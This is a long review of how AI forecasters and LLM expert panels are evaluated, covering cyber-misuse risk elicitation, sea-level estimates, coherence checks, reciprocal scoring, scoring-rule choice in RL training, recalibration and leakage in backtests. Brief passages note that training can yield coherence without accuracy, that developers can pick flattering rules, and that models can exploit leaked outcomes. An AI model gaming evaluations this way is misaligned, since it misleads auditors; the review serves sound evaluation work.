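Human experts can disagree so much that an LLM panel's agreement with them depends on which experts the auditor picks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group with an AI's help would be to successfully develop and deploy malware against a large company. They gave the experts a baseline of 25% without AI and told them which Cybench exercise was the hardest the AI could solve. The study used five exercises, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. The experts followed the IDEA protocol and held the discussion in two separate groups.

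The two groups' final averages were 28% and 27% for an AI that could solve only the easiest exercise, and 72% and 38% for one that could solve the hardest. The first group argued that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. The second group argued that the exercises are isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems. After the discussion, one of its members wrote that the question should be whether an exercise resembles a real network, not how hard it is. Only five experts answered for the hardest exercise, so the gap could depend a lot on who happened to be in each group.

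The two human groups differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the five exercises. Lorenz and Fritz gave the same task to their LLM panels, and GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of the first group. They point out that this is closer than the two human groups were to each other. GPT-5.1 therefore differed from the second group by at least 11.6 points. If the second group was right, GPT-5.1 made the same mistake as the first group. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were on average 12.8 points higher than even the first group's.

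The largest gap between models and humans was on an exercise called "Unbreakable", where the models estimated 51% to 61% and the humans 30% to 39%. Some of the human experts suspected that this exercise takes a long time because it is tedious rather than difficult. The models may have relied too much on solving time.

### Probabilities, counts and a ransom

A larger study suggests that LLM panels come closer to human experts on probabilities than on counts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. (Lorenz and Fritz cite the study as Barrett et al., and Fritz is a co-author of both papers.) For one model, of a ransomware attack on a small company, nine experts estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. The researchers also ran their own LLM panel, with five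 personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The panel answered only once because a second round had not noticeably improved estimates in early trials.

This LLM panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The risk model multiplies the number of groups, the attempts per group, the chance of success and the damage per attack, so these gaps compound. If an LLM panel's figures for groups, attempts and damage are each half the human ones, and its chance of success is the same, the total risk is an eighth as large. In some comparisons, the increase in total risk was more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the LLM ones.

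Lorenz and Fritz repeated the study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, this time with mediation. Both again came close to the human medians on probabilities. For the most capable AI, the medians for the two counts were as follows:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
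| Attempts per year (product) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two LLM panels therefore imply numbers of attacks that differ by a factor of about 19. Both panels listed the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but their estimates differed on how much AI would increase attacks before those limits took effect. Nothing in their written reasons justified one figure over the other.

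The LLM panels' apparent failure on a third quantity, the average ransom, came from an ambiguous question. The experts' worksheet gave a payment rate of 30% and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay. The question asked about the average over all successful attacks, which could mean either $550,000 or $165,000 (30% of $550,000). The human experts started from $550,000, while four of the five panelists on each LLM panel started from $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz specified that the question was about victims who pay, every panelist started within 6% of $550,000.

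Mediation had made the misunderstanding worse. One of the Claude Opus 4.1 panelists had read the question as intended and estimated $575,000 for the least capable AI. The mediator reported an average of $254,000 and noted that one expert was much higher. The panelist then cut its estimate to $275,000, saying it was an outlier. The GPT-5.1 panelist in the same position kept its estimate and explained that the others were probably mixing the ransom with the chance of payment.

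Lorenz and Fritz present the case as an advantage of LLM panels, because they could trace the problem in the models' reasoning and run the question again. This is a real advantage, since a human panel is hard to reconvene. But Lorenz and Fritz had human answers to compare with. An analyst without human answers would have seen eight of ten panelists, on models from two companies, start from the same figure and might have taken this for consensus. An auditor who rewords only the questions on which the LLM panel disagrees with the humans will also overstate how well the two agree.

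Human estimates aren't a fully reliable standard for judging AI estimates either. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group average, as they should if they took the others' disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38. One expert estimated that criminals would do three times worse with AI than without it.

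### Ice sheets

The third comparison is about sea-level rise rather than cybersecurity. In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published a study that used Cooke's classical model to combine 22 experts' estimates of how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will add to sea levels. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the exercise with LLM panels, weighting all panelists equally, and compared the results with those of the 14 human experts whose answers they could use.

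For 2050, in a scenario of strong warming, the human median was 120 millimetres above the earlier trend and both LLM medians were about 65 millimetres above it. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human median, while Claude Opus 4.1's nearly matched it, so the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. The human study was published before the models' training cutoffs, so its results may have been in their training data. However, the models' 2050 estimates were far from the published ones, so they don't appear to be copied.

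Lorenz and Fritz also gave the GPT-5.1 panel measurements made after 2018, which were close to the earlier trend. The panel's median estimates then fell by 11% to 28%. Lowering them was sensible if the earlier estimates had assumed that melting would speed up in those years. But a few years of measurements are weak evidence about 2300, and Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the change was right.

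### Do benchmark results resemble the risks?

The case for trusting an LLM panel's risk estimates depends on whether skill at predicting benchmark scores carries over to estimating risks, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. To predict one agent's score on Cybench, the panel could look at the scores of 19 other agents on the same 40 exercises. An analyst asking about a criminal group has no such list of similar groups with known success rates. The benchmark questions were also all about percentages, so they didn't test the panel on counts, where its estimates differed most from those of human experts.

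Even on the benchmarks, the panel was least accurate when it had to go beyond the data. On CyberGym, its largest calibration gap was for an agent that did better than every agent the panel had seen. Risk analysts often face the same problem, because they want to know about AIs more capable than any that exist. A harder test would hide all the strongest agents and ask the panel to predict their scores from those of the weaker ones.

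Lorenz and Fritz reply that passing their tests is necessary for trusting a panel but does not prove that its estimates are right, since the panel has survived only one attempt to refute it. A panel that failed to predict benchmark scores would be hard to trust on anything less familiar. They add that no method can fully validate estimates of unobservable quantities, including those made by human experts. They recommend using the method to estimate well-specified quantities from evidence the analyst supplies, with extra caution about distant dates and open-ended counts.

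This reply is reasonable, but passing the tests gives fair support to estimates of how often an AI agent will solve a known kind of task, and only weak support to estimates of how many criminals will take up ransomware. In the malware study, Murray and colleagues suggest narrowing this gap with uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with an AI's help. An auditor could also choose seed questions of the same type as the latent quantity, such as counts of reported incidents if the panel has to estimate a number of attacks.

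### Coherence checks

An auditor can find some errors without any outcomes by checking whether the estimates contradict one another. In the ransomware study, the LLM panel sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help criminals less than a weaker one. The researchers had told it that the stronger AI could solve everything the weaker one could, so at least one of the two estimates had to be wrong.

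Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a test for forecasts of events that may be years away. They ask an AI several logically related questions separately and check whether the answers fit together. Their ten checks include the following:

- the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%;
- two wordings of the same question must get the same probability;
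- if one event implies another, it cannot be more likely than the other;
- the probability of A, times the probability of B if A happens, must equal the probability of both.

The last check is especially relevant to risk models, which multiply the probabilities of successive steps.

Paleka and colleagues measure how bad a contradiction is by calculating how much a bettor could win from the AI no matter what happens. Suppose an AI puts 60% on a treaty being in force in 2050 and, when asked separately, 60% on its not being in force. The bettor replaces both forecasts with 50% and receives the difference in log score on each question. If the treaty is in force, the bettor loses ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.182, on the first question. On the second, the AI gave only 40% to what happened, so the bettor gains ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.223. The bettor's total gain is 0.041, or about 4 cents at one dollar per point.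 If the treaty is not in force, the bettor gains on the first question and loses on the second, so the AI loses the same total either way.

More generally, write a for the stated probability of an event and b for the probability implied by the answer to the opposite question, here 100% − 60% = 40%. The guaranteed loss is

−2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

The loss is zero when a equals b and positive otherwise. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the loss is at least 0.01, which is about the loss from giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

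This threshold is too lenient for rare catastrophes. If an AI puts 0.1% on a catastrophe and 99% on no catastrophe, the second answer implies a 1% risk, ten times the first. Yet the guaranteed loss is only 0.005, so the AI passes. An auditor of extreme risks should therefore also check the ratio of the two implied probabilities.

Paleka and colleagues tested language models from 2024, which developers have since replaced with newer ones. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on opposites for 58% of the questions from forecasting platforms. The researchers also created 3,000 checks from 900 questions about events up to 2028. GPT-4o failed 49% of the checks on opposites and 66% of those that multiply two probabilities, but only 7% of those in which one event implies another. The auditor gets these results without waiting until 2028.

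It is less certain how well coherence predicts accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this on questions with known answers by correlating how much forecasters contradicted themselves with their Brier scores. For the multiplication check, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the check on opposites, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, so the more coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate on the news questions. These correlations come from only about a dozen forecasters, some of which were the same model with different prompts. The researchers acknowledge that part of the relationship may exist because better models are both more coherent and more accurate.

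Coherence checks are better at exposing bad estimates than at confirming good ones, because a forecaster can be coherent and wrong. An AI that puts 0.1% on every catastrophe and 99.9% on its absence passes the check on opposites even if the true risk is 10%. An AI that answers 50% to everything passes both that check and the one on different wordings. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusts an AI's forecasts to remove contradictions. It made the forecasts more coherent on the checks it used, but it did not reliably improve their accuracy or performance on other checks. A developer who trained a model to pass such checks might likewise get coherence without accuracy.

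### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, gives forecasters a score even when no outcome will ever be available. It divides them into groups and grades each forecaster on how well they predict another group's forecast. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it for long-range questions.

Suppose the score is the squared distance between a forecaster's report p and the other group's median M, which the forecaster doesn't yet know. The expected score is

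(p − expected value of M)² + variance of M

As with the Brier score, a forecaster's report affects only the first term, so forecasters do best by reporting what they actually expect the other group to say. If they expect that group to study the question carefully and come close to the truth, their best guess at the group's answer is also their best guess at the truth.

Reciprocal scoring doesn't reward honest reports from forecasters who think they know something that the other group doesn't. An expert who believes that the risk of a pandemic is 10% but expects the other group to say 3% will score best by reporting 3%. The method therefore penalizes well-founded dissent, which may be the most valuable contribution to an estimate of an unfamiliar risk. Two groups could also get perfect scores by both reporting 50% on every question.

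*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews two studies by Karger and colleagues. In the first, they randomly assigned participants to reciprocal scoring, an ordinary proper scoring rule, or no scoring. Forecasts under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those without scoring, and slightly but not significantly less accurate than those under the proper rule. Participants under reciprocal scoring also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those under the proper rule.

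According to the review, this experiment may overstate how well the method works. If participants believed the group they had to predict was more skilled than they were, they had a stronger reason to be honest than they would have had with a group of equals. The second study concerned an outcome that nobody can observe, so it shows how to use the method but not whether the answers were accurate.

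Reciprocal scoring works poorly for LLM panels if the groups all use the same model, because two instances can predict each other well by making the same errors. Using models from different companies helps only if their errors differ. On the ransom question, before mediation, the median for the least capable AI was $180,000 in the GPT-5.1 panel and $175,000 in the Claude Opus 4.1 panel. The human median was $550,000. Both LLM panels had misread the question, but each would have received an excellent reciprocal score by reporting its own median.

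## Experiments on how the choice of scoring rule changes the result

All strictly proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts, but they can rank two AIs differently because no AI's forecasts are perfect and each rule weights errors differently. In one set of experiments from 2026, more capable language models did better under the Brier score and worse under the CRPS. In another, one model learned different behaviors depending on which rule its developers used as the training reward.

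### A strategy game with known outcomes

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a forecasting test built on the strategy game Freeciv. Computer-controlled civilizations play one another until turn 60. The forecaster then reads a report on each civilization's cities, treasury, technologies and history, and answers questions about the state of the game 30 to 210 turns later. The researchers get the answers immediately by continuing the game. The models can't have memorized the answers, because a program generates a new game each time.

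The researchers grade answers to the test's 4,655 yes/no questions with the Brier score and answers to its 2,310 numerical questions with the CRPS, which they calculate from the forecaster's 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles. One pair of questions asks whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240 and how many it will have then.

The nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely made almost no errors on questions about turn 60, whose answers are in the report. Forecasting was much harder, and the models' average Brier score rose from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.264 at 210 turns, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Ten people also tried 24 of the numerical questions, and their combined forecast was no better than giving each of the five ranges equal probability. Models that did well on the yes/no questions tended to do well on ForecastBench, a benchmark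 of real events, but the correlation was only 0.43.

A simulated world could also remove much of the luck that makes calibration hard to test. Lee and colleagues suggest running the same world many times with different random numbers and comparing each forecast with the share of runs in which the event happens.

### More capable models, worse numerical forecasts

Merrill and colleagues used these games to test whether more capable models forecast better. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks. They calculated the rank correlation between capability and forecasting score, which is +1 if a more capable model always forecasts better and −1 if it always forecasts worse.

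For numerical forecasts 30 turns ahead, the correlation between model capability and forecasting performance was +0.67. At 210 turns it was −0.42, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02, so the more capable of the 28 models tended to have a worse CRPS. On the yes/no questions about the same worlds, the correlation was +0.45.

The two kinds of question might test different skills, so to rule this out the researchers calculated yes/no probabilities from the numerical forecasts, with the threshold at the median outcome. For the four quantities most prone to collapse, the correlation was +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the CRPS, although both scores came from the same forecasts.

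The reversal occurs because growth often ends in a large fall. In 91% of the worlds, a civilization's treasury fell by more than 40% from its peak. More capable models extrapolated the earlier growth, which raised their 90% quantile but barely changed their 10% quantile. When the treasury fell, the 90% quantile was far above the outcome, so the correlation for its pinball loss went from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210. More capable models still did slightly better at 210 turns on the number of technologies, which cannot fall.

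### How two proper scores can disagree

Suppose two AIs forecast how many cases an epidemic will cause, and the auditor also wants to know whether there will be more than 1,000.

| Number of cases | Cautious AI | Bold AI |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 60% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 0% | 30% |

The actual number of cases is 2,000. On the yes/no question, the cautious AI gave 60% and the bold AI gave 80%, so the bold AI has the better Brier score, 0.04 compared with 0.16.

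The CRPS reverses the order. Between 500 and 2,000 cases, the cautious AI loses 0.16 per case, or 240 in total, and the bold AI loses 0.04 per case, or 60 in total. Between 2,000 and 50,000 cases, the cautious AI loses nothing, but the bold AI loses 0.09 per case, or 4,320 in total, because it put only 70% on the number staying at or below 2,000. The bold AI's CRPS is therefore 4,380, compared with 240 for the cautious AI.

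Warning of a large epidemic can improve an AI's CRPS, where lower is better. If there are 50,000 cases, the bold AI's CRPS is 23,580 and the cautious AI's is 48,240. If the only possible outcomes are 2,000 and 50,000 cases, the bold AI has the better expected score whenever the chance of 50,000 cases is above about 14%.

The result also depends on the unit of measurement. An auditor could score the logarithm of the number of cases, and the scoring rule would still be proper. With 2,000 cases, the bold AI's loss would then be about 1.6 times the cautious AI's, instead of 18 times.

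### Epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation

Something peculiar to the games could cause the effect, so Merrill and colleagues repeated the test on other data. They generated 50 synthetic epidemics in which infections grow exponentially until a public health measure brings them down. The models received the first 60 days as plain numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. As a control, they used series that grow in a straight line and then drop. They also used historical records.

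| Data | Rank correlation between capability and CRPS score |
|---|---|
| Strategy games, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |
| Synthetic epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation, 12 episodes | −0.59 |
| Influenza in US regions | +0.14 |

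The control suggests that a sudden drop alone does not cause the reversal. The paper reports the control result as +0.52 in one appendix and as null in another, but none of the published figures is negative. The influenza result is close to zero. Merrill and colleagues explain that even the most explosive flu epidemics in their historical data overshot much less than the most severe measles outbreaks.

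The measles data are the best real-world evidence. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they knew the growth had broken, so those series can't show how often models fail in this way. For measles, they used all 1,339 state-level seasons with adequate records. More capable models did better at two weeks (correlation +0.64), but the advantage was gone by eight weeks. The long-range result is somewhat fragile, because the correlation at 16 weeks weakens to −0.20 without the three Mistral models.

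The more capable models had better calibrated upper quantiles despite their worse CRPS, both on measles at 16 weeks and in the games at 210 turns. On average, only 21% of measles outcomes and 61% of game outcomes fell below the models' 90% quantiles, and more capable models came closer to 90%. Their CRPS was worse because some of their forecasts were far too high. On measles at 16 weeks, three of the models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while the Mistral models averaged around 400.

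An outcome can be below the 90% quantile only when the model overshoots it, so these huge losses came from a minority of the measles forecasts. A hospital preparing for a severe season might still prefer the higher quantiles. An auditor should therefore report both the median and average CRPS, and how often outcomes exceed each quantile.

Even scoring many yes/no questions can miss such overshoots. Merrill and colleagues calculated Brier scores for measles at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the actual case counts. More capable models did better at all nine, presumably because the heavily penalized overshoots lay above the highest threshold. The paper recommends the CRPS, the log score, or Brier scores at several high thresholds. If Brier scores are used, some thresholds would have to be well above the usual range of outcomes. In the example above, a threshold of 10,000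 cases would have shown the bold AI's error.

### Knowing the history did not always help

The models might have forecast better if the prompts had identified the data. When the researchers named the country and start date of each COVID-19 series, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the subject also weakened the effect for house prices, measles and synthetic epidemics. It made no difference for hyperinflation, although models asked directly about the same episodes identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. Claude Opus 4.6's forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize them, but its median was about seven million times too high.

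A general warning that the trend "may or may not continue" did not help on COVID-19 or hyperinflation, and helped only partly on house prices.

Models that differ in capability also differ in other ways, such as developer and release date. The researchers therefore compared four versions of one model, Llama 3.1, on 100 synthetic epidemics. The versions had 70 billion or 405 billion parameters, and each size was tested before and after the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. At 210 days, post-training made the CRPS more than ten times worse in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller size and 63% for the larger. It never did so on the straight-line series. This is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation across companies, but it covers only one family of models.

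Most of the models outside the games ran with minimal reasoning effort, but this probably doesn't explain the result. Three of the most capable models did about as badly on long-range measles forecasts with extended reasoning as without it. Among the 11 models that reasoned by default in the games, the correlation was −0.56, though with so few models this is not statistically significant.

A more serious limit for risk forecasting is that most of the tests collected only five quantiles from the models. They collected no forecasts above the 90% quantile, where a catastrophe with a 1% chance would be.

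### One model trained with five rules

The choice of scoring rule also matters before an audit, when a developer uses the rule for training. Turtel and colleagues trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events. They used a different proper scoring rule as the reward for each version and kept the data, settings and number of training steps the same. They then tested each version on 965 other questions, with five answers per question.

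The table includes the AUC, which is the probability that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Higher values are better for both the log score and the AUC.

| Reward | Log score | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | −0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | −0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
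| Brier | −0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | −0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score. Because 28.5% of the test events happened, always forecasting 28.5% would score 0.204. Relative to that baseline, the untrained model has a skill of 0.09, and the models trained with the log and Brier rewards have a skill of about 0.19.

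The differences between rewards are much less certain. With 965 questions spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.03. Luck could therefore account for much of the gap between 0.043 and 0.057, though it is unlikely to explain the untrained model's 0.110.

Most of the rewards had only one training run. Turtel and colleagues did train three models with the log reward and three with the Brier reward. The log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 vs. 0.1662) and a lower average ECE (0.043 vs. 0.066), although one log-trained model had an ECE of 0.063.

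Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, which has a commercial interest in showing that this kind of training works. The company's proprietary software produced the questions, so outsiders would find it hard to rebuild the dataset.

### Why the same ideal answer teaches different habits

With unlimited data and successful training, all five rewards should lead to the same honest forecasts, but this training lasted only 200 steps. The model gave eight answers to each question, and the training program made the answers that earned more than the average reward of the eight more likely. The strength of each correction depends on how far apart the rewards are, which differs from rule to rule.

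Suppose the event happens. Under the log reward, raising the forecast from 1% to 10% gains 2.30, while raising it from 50% to 90% gains 0.59. Under the Brier reward, the same changes gain 0.17 and 0.24. The log reward therefore gives about four times as much for reducing a very confident mistake as for improving an uncertain forecast, while the Brier reward gives less for the first than for the second. A model trained with the log reward may learn sooner to avoid extreme errors, which would fit its lower ECE.

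The experiment doesn't isolate this cause. For example, the model trained with Beta(8,8) wrote about seven times as much text per answer as the one trained with the spherical score, so the models did not receive the same amount of computation.

A common variant of this training method divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation within each group of answers. With this variant, a model can learn to report the wrong probability even when the reward is proper. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the probability that a model trained this way learns to report.

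Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model's answers all lie close to 10%. Under a smooth proper rule, the rewards vary about nine times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. This larger variation lets the rare events balance the common non-events. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so by the formula of Ye and colleagues, the model learns as if the odds were 1 to 81 instead of 1 to 9. Its forecast moves towards about 1.2%.

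They tested this by training the model GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, using both the Brier and the log reward. With the division, both scores got steadily worse during training, but the model picked the right answer about as often, so an audit based on accuracy would have missed the decline. Turtel and colleagues left the division out, so it does not affect their comparison.

### Bias, information and noise

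Two models can reach similar Brier scores in different ways. Turtel and colleagues examined this with the bias-information-noise split, which their co-author Ville Satopää had proposed with others in 2021. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. Information is the variation between forecasts that corresponds to what happens, and noise is the rest of the variation. For example, a model is noisy if it answers 20% and then 40% to the same question with no new evidence.

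Nobody can observe these parts directly, so the method infers them from the forecasts and outcomes. It assumes that a hidden, normally distributed quantity determines whether each event happens and that the forecaster sees an imperfect signal of that quantity. It then estimates the signal's average error, how closely the signal tracks the hidden quantity and how much irrelevant variation it contains. These estimates may be wrong if the assumptions don't hold.

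The table shows how much each part reduced the Brier score the method estimated for the untrained model. Negative numbers mean the part got worse.

| Reward | From bias | From noise | From information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Brier | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Spherical | 6.4% | −0.4% | 2.2% |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7% | −1.6% | 3.7% |

The log and Brier rewards each reduced the estimated score by about 10%. The log-trained model became less noisy, while the Brier-trained model began using more information. This contrast also appeared in the three repeated runs, so it is better supported than the small differences in overall score.

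Combining several answers from a model partly cancels their noise. Taking the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610, and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627. A user who acts on a single answer has more reason to want a model with little noise.

### Recalibration after the fact

A developer can also correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. Platt scaling, the best-known method, turns a forecast p into a corrected forecast p′ by

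ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a · ln(p/(1 − p)) + b

The developer chooses the a and b that give the best log score on questions with known outcomes. An a above 1 moves forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and an a below 1 moves them towards 50%. With b at zero, an a of 0.5 turns 1% into 9%, while an a of √3 turns 20% into 8%. Isotonic regression, another common method, replaces each forecast with the value that the pool-adjacent-violators procedure assigns to it.

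*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Platt scaling on 1,614 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket. The scaling reduced Claude Sonnet 4's ECE from 0.104 to 0.034 and its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129, while its AUC stayed at 0.723.

The AUC didn't change because this kind of correction keeps the forecasts in the same order. The correction also can't separate two events that had the same forecast.

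Ye and colleagues distinguish an information gap, which arises when an AI fails to find relevant evidence, from a reporting gap, which arises when it draws the wrong probability from the evidence it has. Recalibration can fix only reporting errors that follow a pattern. To measure both gaps, they gave several models fixed sets of articles. When given the same articles, their trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained model on the Brier score summed over all possible answers. The articles that the trained model had found improved every model's score by 0.011 to 0.016, so most of the measured gain came from better reporting.

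Recalibration may provide some of the gain from training more easily. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007. A developer who claims that training taught a model to forecast should compare the trained model with a recalibrated version of the untrained one.

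A correction that improves forecasts on one set of questions can make them worse on another. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports better Brier scores after Platt scaling with the parameter a fixed at √3. When *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same correction to a different set of forecasts, the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. In the study by Dai and colleagues, a correction fitted to Metaculus and Polymarket questions raised Qwen3-32B's ECE from 0.097 to 0.148 on Kalshi questions.

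Developers can fit a separate adjustment for each source of questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does this because its model tends to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. The paper warns that some of its calibration results may be too optimistic, since forecasts of the same question on different dates could appear in both the fitting and the test data. An auditor should put all forecasts of one question in the same data set.

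Dai and colleagues went beyond recalibration by training a small language model that reads the question as well as the first forecast, and learns from human forecasts as well as outcomes. The small model raised Claude Sonnet 4's AUC from 0.723 to 0.742, and on the Kalshi questions it reduced Qwen3-32B's ECE from 0.097 to 0.059. Because it adds information, an auditor should treat it as part of the forecasting system.

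None of these methods helps much with the rarest risks or with latent quantities, because there are too few outcomes, if any, to fit a correction.

### Fixing the rules before the audit

A developer who can choose the scoring rule after seeing the results can present any of several models as the best. Turtel and colleagues found that the log-trained model came first on the log score, the ECE and Beta(2,8), while the Brier-trained model came first on the Brier score, the AUC, the spherical score and Beta(8,8). An auditor should therefore choose the scoring rule, the thresholds, the unit of measurement and any recalibration before seeing any outcomes.

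The scoring rule has to cover the part of the range that matters to the user. For epidemics, this means scoring the whole distribution or asking about case counts far above the usual range. For extreme risks, the auditor should also ask for higher quantiles, such as the 99%, because a forecaster who gives only a 90% quantile has not said how bad the worst tenth of outcomes could be.

The auditor should also grade a model by at least one rule that its developer did not use for training. The model trained with Beta(8,8), which puts most of its weight on thresholds near 50%, scored −0.111 under that rule, better than the untrained model's −0.130. But under Beta(2,8), which gives more weight to low probabilities, it scored −0.109, slightly worse than the untrained model's −0.107.

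## The record of AI forecasters on real events

Much of the early evidence that language models forecast as well as people came from backtests, in which a system gets only information from before some past date and predicts what happened next. Backtests save developers months of waiting, but they are less reliable than tests on events that haven't happened yet.

### How answers leak into tests on past events

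*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's published training cutoff is only a guide to what its training data contains. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o, and the model reported no knowledge of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of the meeting, 15 November 2023. The answer could have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Instructing a model to ignore information about outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Metaculus (2026), in a synthesis of its own analyses and about 80 outside sources, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score when models only simulated ignorance of the outcomes.

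Researchers can also get models' cutoff dates wrong. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and assumed that none of them knew the outcomes of events settled on or after 30 June 2025. The paper lists later cutoffs for three of the four Claude models, the latest in January 2026, so those models may have seen some of the answers.

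Restricting a system's web searches by date doesn't reliably keep later information out of the results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", restricted to the months before the group won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and got a page that mentioned the prize. Website owners update old pages without changing the date. Even the rank of an unchanged page can reveal later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 put the city's Institute of Virology near the top, because the ranking reflected what people have wanted to know about Wuhan since then.

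The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a model can infer that the question is from a backtest run in 2025, it can rule out "yes", because nobody could confirm that answer until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, can be answered this way without forecasting.

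Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event tend to hint at their answers, because newspapers mostly report what happened. One set includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Even weak classifiers used such hints to get more than 80% of the set's yes/no questions right.

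Metaculus doesn't accept backtests as proof that an AI forecasts as well as the best humans. In one backtest it reviewed, a language model beat the human crowd on 177 questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952. But the researchers had recalibrated the model's forecasts and not the crowd's. Without recalibration, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

### How the live tests work

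The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which issues 500 questions per round. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from series such as counts of armed clashes, economic statistics and share prices. The other half are market questions, taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. Entrants may use any tools they like. For each market question, they see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, which serves as the crowd's probability.

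Metaculus (2026) described its test, FutureEval, in February. The test consists of a leaderboard for general-purpose models that all get the same prompt, tournaments in which developers' own bots compete for $175,000 a year in prizes, and human forecasts for comparison. The strongest human forecasts come from the Pros, forecasters whom Metaculus picks for their track records. The Pros answer a random sample of the bots' questions and have two days for each. They can see and discuss one another's forecasts, which are hidden from the bots.

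The leaderboard leaves out specialised systems such as FutureSearch, as Astral Codex Ten points out, so it understates what the best systems can do. Metaculus found that the five best bots of autumn 2025 beat the plain models by 5 to 11 points per question. The plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that a good forecasting program is worth around nine months of model progress.

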